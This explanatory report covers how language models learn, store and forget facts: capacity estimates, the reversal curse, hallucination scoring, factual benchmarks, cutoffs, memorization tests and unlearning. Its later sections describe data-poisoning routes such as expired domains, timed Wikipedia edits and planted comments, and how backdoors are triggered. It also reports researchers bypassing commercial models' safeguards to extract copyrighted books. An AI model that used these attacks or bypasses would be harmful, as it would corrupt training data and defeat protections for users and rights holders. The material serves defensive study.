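Language models can often recognize a fact before they can recall it, much as people can often pick out a name from a list before they can produce it unaided. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight open models, using ten paraphrased sentences for each fact. As training went on, they asked each model to produce the answer ("What is the cure for this disease?") and to judge a proposed one ("Is this the cure?"). Every model learned to judge answers before it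 learned to produce them, and for a while some could recognize most of the facts while recalling almost none. This gap was not visible in the training loss, which fell smoothly throughout.

Recognition also lasted longer than recall. When the team then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and then levelled off. When they replaced an answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but still accepted both. A model retrained after Ostley's election might name Joan Pettit when asked for the mayor, and still answer yes when asked whether the mayor is Martin Cole.

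These experiments used fine-tuning, which is far more concentrated than pretraining. To see whether the pattern holds for commercial models, the team asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share index values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For older and less widely reported events, the models often could not recall the answer, though they could sometimes recognize it. For more recent and better covered events they could do both, except that recall of lottery numbers lagged behind recognition in every year. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had to infer how much text the models had seen on each subject, but it fits the controlled results.

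A model that recalls a fact may still fail to build on it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by giving each continent an arbitrary animal. They taught a model that the emblem of Paris is a crab, without explaining the rule, and asked for the emblem of Munich. A model that uses its knowledge that both cities are in Europe will answer "crab". Across 70 relations and eleven models, success was less closely related to how well the model recalled the original facts than to how easily a simple classifier could read them from its internal activity. Within each model, the correlation between readability and success was between 0.87 and 0.92. It stayed at 0.70 or above when the researchers controlled for recall, the frequency of the subjects in pretraining text and the size of the relation. These correlations don't prove that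 readable storage causes success, but Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier results support that explanation too.

### How much fits in a weight

Researchers measure a model's capacity in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one name from about a million takes 20 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, a later part of the same series, measured capacity with up to 20 million invented people. They drew each person's attributes at random from fixed lists, which allow about 212 trillion combinations. That comes to 47.6 bits per person, plus a few bits for the name. They counted the bits a model had learned as

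N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations, and p₁ and p₂ the model's losses on the names and on the attributes. If the model guesses the attributes at random, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the second term is zero. If it knows them perfectly, p₂ is zero and it gets credit for all 47.6 bits. The sum ignores ordinary phrases such as "she spent her early years in", because they carry no knowledge.

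After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of very different shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Converting the weights to 8-bit numbers after training made no noticeable difference, but converting them to 4-bit numbers cut capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. The main experiment used clean, uniform text and models with at most half a billion weights. The researchers estimate that a model with seven billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. This estimate assumes that those 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which the researchers believe but didn't measure.

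Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, and the team added up the bits this saved across the dataset, compared with 11 per token. As the dataset grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million weights, that was about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences.

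The 3.6-bit and 2-bit estimates come from experiments that measured different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the first as a refinement of the second. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of the data that the model retained, in whatever form. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the attributes and names, while the same weights also had to produce grammatical English. They also confirmed that the models could be fine-tuned to answer questions about what they had stored, which storage alone doesn't guarantee. The 2-bit estimate is therefore more relevant to how many facts a model can hold.

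Both numbers depend on the experimental setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels instead of random text, and got 0.78 or 0.83 bits per weight, depending on how the line was fitted.

### Two gigabytes and fifteen trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per weight, its capacity is 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. At about four bytes per token, the corpus would take up some 60 terabytes as plain text, 30,000 times as much. (The paper gives about 7 terabytes, but that is less than half a byte per token, too little for plain text.)

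This ratio is misleading because text is highly compressible. After "the mayor of", the word "the" or the name of a town hardly needs storing. Suppose a good model has an average loss of 2.1 per token, which is about 3 bits. The corpus then compresses to 45 trillion bits, or 5.6 terabytes. That is still 2,800 times the capacity of the model, which has one bit for every 940 tokens it trains on. At 3.6 bits per weight, the ratio is still about 1,600, so by either estimate the weights cannot contain even a compressed copy of the corpus.

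The model doesn't divide its capacity evenly, so the average is a poor guide to any particular passage. At 3 bits per token, 2 gigabytes would hold about 5 billion tokens, which leaves room for a great deal of text that the corpus repeats. Finding out whether a model can reproduce a given passage word for word requires testing it directly.

Despite this comparison, the facts in the corpus might fit in the model, because each fact takes up space only once, no matter how many pages repeat it. If a mayor's name takes 20 bits to specify, 16 billion bits is enough for 800 million such facts. But Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 exposures per fact to reach 2 bits per weight. Showing a model 800 million facts 1,000 times each, in sentences of 20 tokens, would take 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than the entire corpus. Most rare facts may therefore go unlearned because the corpus repeats them too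 few times, rather than because the model lacks space.

Other estimates of capacity are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would require about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

Morris and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary text stores details of individual passages while the dataset is small enough to fit within its capacity. Once the dataset exceeds that capacity, the model stores less about each passage and gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The team theorizes that a model without room for separate passages has to save space by using what they have in common. This helps it learn grammar or arithmetic, but not the name of a mayor, which can't be worked out from the names of other mayors.

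### Learning a fact in one direction

Next-token prediction trains a model to predict each token from the text before it, so the model can learn some facts in only one direction. Training on "The mayor of Ostley is Joan Pettit" makes the model more likely to produce "Joan Pettit" after "The mayor of Ostley is", but does not directly make it more likely to produce "Ostley" after "Joan Pettit is the mayor of".

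Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that this failure can be complete. In their main test, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes it, they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities. Some celebrities appeared only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others only with the description first. When the researchers gave a model the second half of a sentence it had learned, the correct first half was no more probable than random words. The problem is in the weights, since a model can usually reverse the sentence when the original is in its context.

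Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because a few facts occur very often and most occur rarely. A famous fact appears in both directions, but a rare one may appear in only one. They trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept intact. With the same amount of computing, this gave far better results on reversed questions than ordinary training.

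The form of the training task also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80% on one reversed task where Llama scored 0%. But training on both sides does not always help. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies, BERT-type models, which also read in both directions, could answer questions about what they had learned only if the answer was a single word or a few independent words.

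All of these results come from older models. The developers of a current model can avoid much of the problem by rewriting important facts in both directions before training, although this adds tokens to the training data. The method only works for facts they have thought to rewrite, and most of what is on the web is not among them.

### Sources too small to teach anything

The amount a model learns from a source can change abruptly, rather than in proportion, as the source's share of the training mixture changes. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu et al., 2025) reports experiments that mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. The model learned almost none of the biographies when their share was below a certain threshold, even with long training, but the number it learned rose quickly above that threshold. Model size had a similar threshold, with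 models just below it learning very few biographies and models just above it learning most of them.

Their explanation is that different parts of the corpus compete for limited capacity. In a simplified version, let M be the model's capacity in bits and suppose that its loss on web text falls as A·M^(−α), where A and α are positive constants. One more bit of capacity then lowers that loss by αA·M^(−α−1). If the model spends the bit on a fact that comes up with frequency f, it saves one bit each time, which lowers the loss by about f. Storing the fact therefore pays only if

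f > αA·M^(−α−1)

The biographies all occur about equally often, so they are either all below the threshold or all above it. As a model grows, each extra bit of capacity improves its predictions of web text less, so the threshold drops. Doubling the capacity cuts the threshold by more than half. A small model can therefore learn nothing from one source in a mixture that suits a large model, and a trial run with a small model may wrongly suggest that the source is useless.

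Allen-Zhu and Li had already seen the effect of this competition in 2024. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the capacity available for useful facts fell to a twentieth, even though the model saw each fact 100 times. With 1,000 exposures, most of the loss disappeared. Putting a special token before each useful passage, much as a site's address might precede its pages, also reduced the loss, and capacity fell only by half. The model learned without other guidance that text with this marker was worth storing.

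Gu and colleagues propose two remedies. A developer can drop part of a source at random and repeat the rest more often, so that the remaining facts rise above the threshold. The developer can also add short restatements of the facts, which raises their frequency while adding few tokens. If a company's records can make up only a thousandth of the mixture, the model may learn more from a tenth of them than from all of them.

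This account and the learnability threshold of Chang and colleagues both predict that a model will fail to learn facts it sees too rarely. Chang and colleagues attribute the failure to the model forgetting a fact between exposures, while Gu and colleagues attribute it to other text making better use of the model's capacity. The experiments so far don't show which cause matters more in a large model. More frequent exposure helps in both cases, but larger batches address only the forgetting.

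### Why some false answers are to be expected

A model that has not reliably learned a fact can still produce a fluent answer about it. If the answer is false but stated confidently, researchers call it a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that some hallucinations result from the statistics of pretraining, even when the corpus contains no errors, and that they persist because of common ways of scoring tests.

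The paper argues that any model that generates statements can also be used to judge them, by accepting a statement whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that rarely generated false statements would be a good judge. So wherever true and false statements are hard to tell apart, a model must also generate false ones. The paper shows that, apart from some correction terms, the rate of false statements is at least twice the judge's error rate.

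Some facts are hard to judge because they follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from their name. For such facts, the paper uses a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The argument depends on the model's probabilities roughly matching the frequencies in its training text, which the next-token loss encourages.

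Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right about Ostley's mayor scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Developers who select models by such scores will therefore favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The expected score for answering with confidence p is then

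p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 75%.

The scoring rule is mathematically sound, but how much it would change depends on how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Davidson and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because a model that can recognize a wrong answer can sometimes be made to check its own. However, their models kept accepting outdated answers. No single value of t suits every use. Someone trying to remember a film's name may accept a guess that would be unacceptable in a question about a drug dose.

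Mehri and Schütze object to the premise, which they find throughout this line of work, that a model should never assert anything its training data didn't state or imply. If a corpus describes a woman who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes in French, a model ought to infer that French is her native language, even though this might be false. A model that never made such inferences would make fewer errors but be much less useful. The objection is weaker for birthdays and mayors, where there is nothing to infer from.

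The lower bound also applies only to models that answer from their weights straight after pretraining. A model that abstains or looks up the answer can avoid the error, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable. For models that answer from memory, the bound probably understates the problem, because it counts only facts that appear once in the corpus. The experiments on forgetting and capacity suggest that a model may need to see a fact hundreds of times to learn it. The bound also leaves out facts the model has stored in a form it can't use to answer the question.

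## Testing what the model knows and what it can repeat word for word

Developers have to ask a model questions to find out what it knows. Nobody can read its knowledge off its weights, and the training loss is an average over the whole corpus, so it doesn't show whether the model learned any particular fact. Developers also need a separate test for what the model can recite, because the small models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments could reproduce a biography almost perfectly and still fail questions about it.

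### Asking questions with search switched off

If a model can search during a test, its score also depends on the search engine and how well the model uses it. To measure the knowledge stored in the model's weights, a tester sends each question through the developer's programming interface, with no tools or documents. A chat app is less suitable because it may run searches automatically.

The best-known test is SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, each meant to have one undisputed answer that won't change over time. A question about who won Ostley's mayoral election in May 2026 would qualify, but one about who the mayor is now would not. The question writers also looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong. In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's safety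 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factual tests that Anthropic ran without search, including SimpleQA Verified. On another of them, an internal set of hard questions, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 41% right.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a larger test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded any that were ambiguous. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question asking for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct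 and "28.0" is incorrect.

### How a penalty changes the ranking

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers everything, while model B declines when it is unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 55 | 0 | −10 |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |

Model A wins if only right answers count. If each wrong answer costs k points, A scores 45 − 55k and B scores 40 − 10k. They tie when k is 1/9, so even a small penalty puts B ahead. AA-Omniscience sets k at 1:

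index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partly correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of questions the model declined.

Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence level of 50%, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. They want the question to state that level, but the AA-Omniscience prompt says only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The score therefore depends partly on how cautious this wording makes each model. A model that declined every question would score zero, yet it would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

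The penalty also changed the ranking of real models. At launch, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting shared the top accuracy score of 39%, but it got about 49% of the questions wrong, for an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much cheaper model, got 16% right and about 22% wrong, for an index of −6.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. Among models with public weights, larger ones got more questions right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

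### Scores in late 2026

In late 2025, the best of 40 models scored 13 on the index and only four scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 40 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

On the harder set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon led at the start of November with an index score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so given its index score it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its index score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on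 the index, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

Newer models do not always hallucinate less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right on the earlier version of the test, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These changes cancelled out, so both models had the same index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose by four points.

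OpenAI's own hallucination figures are far lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page and found that Astra's rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. Artificial Analysis reports 92% for Sol because it chooses hard questions and leaves correct answers out of the denominator, which makes its rates much higher than a plain share of wrong answers would be. The two companies' figures shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

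Part of a Claude model's score can come from another model's weights, because Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to an older model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its whole set of evaluations, mostly on scientific questions.

Leaked questions are less of a worry here. Artificial Analysis publishes some questions and keeps the rest private. Models trained on the published questions should score higher on them, but across 86 models, scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the private ones.

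Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a newer model, lists results from 14 evaluations, but none tests short factual answers without search. A company that wants such a score can run the public questions itself, though it would learn more from a few hundred questions about its own subject. When AA-Omniscience launched, different models led in law, business and health, and all of its questions were in English. The company should also include some questions that ask the model to judge a proposed answer, because Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognize facts they can't recall.

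### Finding the effective cutoff

Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions concern facts first published in 2025, so the test shows very little about a model's most recent knowledge. Most users rely on the developer's stated cutoff for that.

TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic's product page gives neither date. TecAdmin says it took its dates from the companies' pages, but Anthropic's technical documentation is a safer source for anyone who depends on the cutoff. The site also lists two OpenAI models released together on 17 November with different cutoffs, 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1 June for GPT-6.2 Sol.

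A model's stated cutoff can refer to different dates. Anthropic's documentation defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, though the training data may end later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 for both dates. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, the company put the reliable cutoff at February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the model was trained on data up to July 2025.

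Suppose a model's stated cutoff is June 2026, a month after Ostley's election. Its corpus may contain the newspaper report and little else about Joan Pettit, because people write about an event for years, and the crawl collected only the first few weeks of that writing. The model's knowledge therefore gets gradually thinner as the cutoff approaches. A model's effective cutoff for a subject is the date up to which it really knows that subject.

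In *Dated Data*, Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured this date for models that reveal their token probabilities. They collected monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles, spanning several years, and calculated how well each model predicted each version. A model trained mostly on the November version will predict that text better than the versions from October or the following May. The month the model predicts best, with the lowest loss, is its effective cutoff for that source.

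For several open models, the effective cutoff was well before the stated one, and it varied by source within the same model. The team traced this to how developers had built the corpora. New Common Crawl snapshots contain many old copies of pages, and deduplication often misses versions of an article that differ by a few edits, so a corpus can include many outdated versions alongside the latest one.

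A model may also give an older fact even when it knows the newer one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao et al., 2024) found that Llama 2 models with a 2022 cutoff mostly answered questions as if the year were 2019. Training them to answer as of a particular year brought out more recent knowledge already in the weights.

Providers of commercial models rarely show the probabilities a model assigns to text a tester supplies, so the tester has to use questions about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses such questions to find the point at which a model's answers about recent events get worse. A company can run a smaller version by writing perhaps 50 questions of similar difficulty for each month, including some months after the model's release. The training data can't include events from those later months, so the model's score on them is the rate it achieves by guessing.

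Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of questions about January 2026, 55% about March, 20% about May, and 4% about July and every later month, where it is only guessing. If the company defines the effective cutoff as the point where the score falls to half its usual level, the cutoff is in April, even though the developer states June. The company should run a separate question set for each kind of source it cares about, because scores on football results might stay high until June while scores on local elections drop in February.

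Asking the model for its cutoff is no substitute for testing it, because its answer may come from text about an earlier model or from a date its developer put in the context.

### When a passage counts as memorized

A model has memorized a passage verbatim if it can reproduce the passage word for word. The usual test is to give the model the start of a passage and check whether it continues correctly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some string of k tokens followed by s, and the model produces s when given those k tokens. The definition assumes that the software always chooses the most probable next token.

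Suppose a tester gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a history of Ostley and compares its continuation with the last 50. The model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 49 of those 50 tokens, but at the remaining position it assigns 0.40 to the correct token and 0.50 to another. The software picks the other token, so the passage is not extractable under the strict definition.

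Chat products, however, usually choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The probability of the whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.40 ≈ 0.24

The model would produce the passage in about one attempt in four. If p is the chance of producing it in one attempt, the chance of producing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 94% for ten attempts. The strict test can also overstate how reliably a model repeats a passage. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the model passes, but a single random attempt reproduces all 50 tokens only 8% of the time.

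Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization through probabilistic discoverable extraction*, therefore proposed reporting the probability of extraction within a given number of attempts. With an open model, the tester can run the passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens, without generating any text.

Even a low probability can be strong evidence that a model has seen a passage before. At the average loss of 2.1 per token assumed earlier, a 50-token stretch of unfamiliar text has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁵, less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. A model that gives a passage of that length a probability of 1 in 1,000 has almost certainly seen it or something very close to it, unless the passage is one that anyone could continue, such as a list of consecutive numbers.

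To test how easily a model memorizes, a developer can plant random strings in the corpus before training, some once and others 10 or 100 times, and test for them afterwards. These strings, known as canaries, occur nowhere else, so the developer knows how often each one appears in the training data. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization of ordinary text increased with the number of copies in the corpus, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Deduplication therefore reduces memorization, but it can't catch a sentence that thousands of different pages quote.

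### Books in open and commercial models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the probabilistic test to 200 books and 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first half of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the second half.

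Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the book's first few words, it could generate nearly the whole text when the software chose each token by a fixed rule rather than at random.

The results varied widely by book and by model. In the team's first published results, Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct continuation a probability of at least 50% for about 42% of the Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13%. For the first Llama model of similar size, it was only about 4% of the Harry Potter book. Popular books are widely quoted on the web, and a developer may also train on the same book several times, but only Meta could say how much each contributed.

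These results fit the capacity estimates, which leave room for models to memorize text that appears often in the corpus. Cooper and colleagues point out that plaintiffs and defendants in copyright cases have both made sweeping claims that the measurements don't support. The discussion of legal duties covers court rulings on memorized text.

Commercial models have safeguards meant to stop recitation, and outsiders can't see their token probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four of these models. The researchers first asked each model to complete a short phrase from the start of a book. If the completion scored at least 0.6 on a similarity scale, they repeatedly asked the model to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

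The researchers then measured how much of the book the models reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the highest figures were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. Extraction did not succeed with every book.

These percentages don't rank the models by how much they have memorized. The researchers used different settings for each model, choosing whatever produced the most text, and a model that refuses to repeat a passage may still have it in its weights. The results do show that the safeguards of early 2025 could fail. All four models are now several generations old, so the figures can't be applied to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 without a new test.

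### Filtering the output

The quickest remedy for word-for-word repetition is to filter the model's output without changing its weights. Software compares each response with an index of protected text and blocks any match above a certain length. The model's developer can add a passage to the index within minutes of a complaint. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for example, has an option to block suggestions that match public code over a stretch of about 150 characters.

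A filter that blocks only exact copies misses text with small changes. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) built a filter that perfectly prevented word-for-word copying and found that the model still produced memorized text with altered spacing, spelling or capitals. Looser matching catches more of this text but also blocks legitimate quotation, such as a line from a statute. A filter is also useless once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can leave it out.

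### Retraining without the text

The most thorough remedy is to remove the text from the corpus and retrain from scratch, but for a leading model this costs far too much to do for a single request. The developer also has to find every copy. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed the passages that a model could complete, trained a new model from scratch and found that it could still complete some of them. The corpus still contained near-duplicates and shorter fragments that the model could piece together.

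Developers usually keep a list of removals and apply it to the next model. Until then, the current model stays in use behind a filter.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to get the effect of retraining by adjusting the finished model. The simplest reverses the training step. The developer collects the text to forget, along with other text on which the model should keep performing well, and updates the weights by

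w ← w + η∇L_F − ηλ∇L_R

where L_F is the loss on the text to forget, L_R is the loss on the text to retain, and λ sets how much weight the second gets. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Without the retention term, the model soon gets worse at everything. Other methods include circuit breaking and training the model to give a substitute answer.

*MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight methods for removing training data from models with seven billion weights, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced word-for-word repetition, but they also made the models less useful in general, and the damage grew with successive removal requests.

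A developer needs more than the original prefix test to check the result, because an unlearned model may refuse to continue a passage from its opening but still continue it from the middle or answer questions about it. The best comparison is a model trained without the text, which is practical only at small scale. The unlearned model should not do conspicuously worse than this comparison model. If it assigns an extremely low probability to the right continuation of a famous sentence, anyone who looks can tell what the developer tried to remove.

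### Whether unlearned material returns

Information usually stays in a model's weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, fine-tuned the models on some of those facts, and asked about the others. If unlearning had removed the other facts from the weights, this training could not have restored them. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

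Suppose a developer uses unlearning to make a model forget the mayors of 100 towns. If someone then looked up 50 of the names and trained the model on them, the model would also state most of the other 50. Unlearning had mostly stopped the model from stating the names but left them in the weights.

Forgotten material can also return by accident when people convert a model's weights to 4-bit numbers, as they often do to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve general performance. At full precision, the unlearned models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after conversion to 4 bits they had 83% of it. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding gives many of them the same value they would have had without unlearning.

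More recent work has not overturned these results for methods that adjust a finished model. In O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 biology experiments, fine-tuning restored the knowledge far sooner in models adjusted after training than in models trained on filtered data. A model's behaviour straight after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed. A developer should fine-tune the model on related text, convert it to lower precision and test it again after each step.

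*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Bruce Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more promising approach, which is to train a new model to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model learns how the unlearned model behaves but has little opportunity to pick up knowledge that the unlearned model no longer shows. A variant that starts from a partly randomized copy of the unlearned model's weights resisted relearning about as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing. The experiments used small models, and for a leading model, even 60% of the computing needed for training would be too much for removing one book or one person's records. The method could make sense for a large batch of removals, or before a developer releases weights that it can't take back.

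## Guarding the corpus against planted text

Data poisoning means planting text in a corpus to change how the trained model behaves. This is possible because most pretraining text comes from sites that developers don't control. An attacker can publish a website, edit Wikipedia, comment on other people's pages, or buy a lapsed web address that a dataset still lists. Contractors who write examples for fine-tuning can plant text more directly.

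Some attackers want to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular piece of text, the trigger, appears in its context, and then responds in a way the attacker chose. Other attackers want the model to repeat a falsehood to anyone who asks about the subject, or to favour one company's products. Prompt injection is a separate attack that doesn't involve training, in which the attacker hides instructions in a live page for a connected model to read.

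### From a web page to the corpus

Most early research assumed that an attacker could alter a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed two ways to do it. One targets datasets that are only lists of web addresses, mostly for images, whose users download the files from the original sites. When a site's owner stops paying for the address, an attacker can buy it and serve different files. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections.

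The other way was to edit Wikipedia just before it made one of its regular downloadable copies. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but by then the copy contains it. The team estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles, although bans and limits on rapid editing would probably have kept the real figure lower. The team altered no data, and found no sign in the two image collections they checked that anyone had used the first method.

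After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a hash of every image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download program. The team told Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, about the timing problem and recommended copying articles in random order or holding each copy back for review.

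Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a later change of ownership doesn't affect a corpus built from it. But anyone who can post on a page before the crawl can add text to the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such text gets through. They put planted comments into stored copies of pages, without touching any live site, and ran the copies through the filters for Olmo 3's corpus. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment system. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters:

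0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt on a random page therefore succeeds about 0.13% of the time. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the planted text had little effect on whether a page passed. To get 250 pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they chose only pages with comments. Both figures assume that the sites' spam protection lets the comments through, which the team didn't test.

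### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to describe the size of an attack as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of their corpus. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens. If an attack's success depends on the share poisoned, larger corpora are safer because an attacker has to plant more text.

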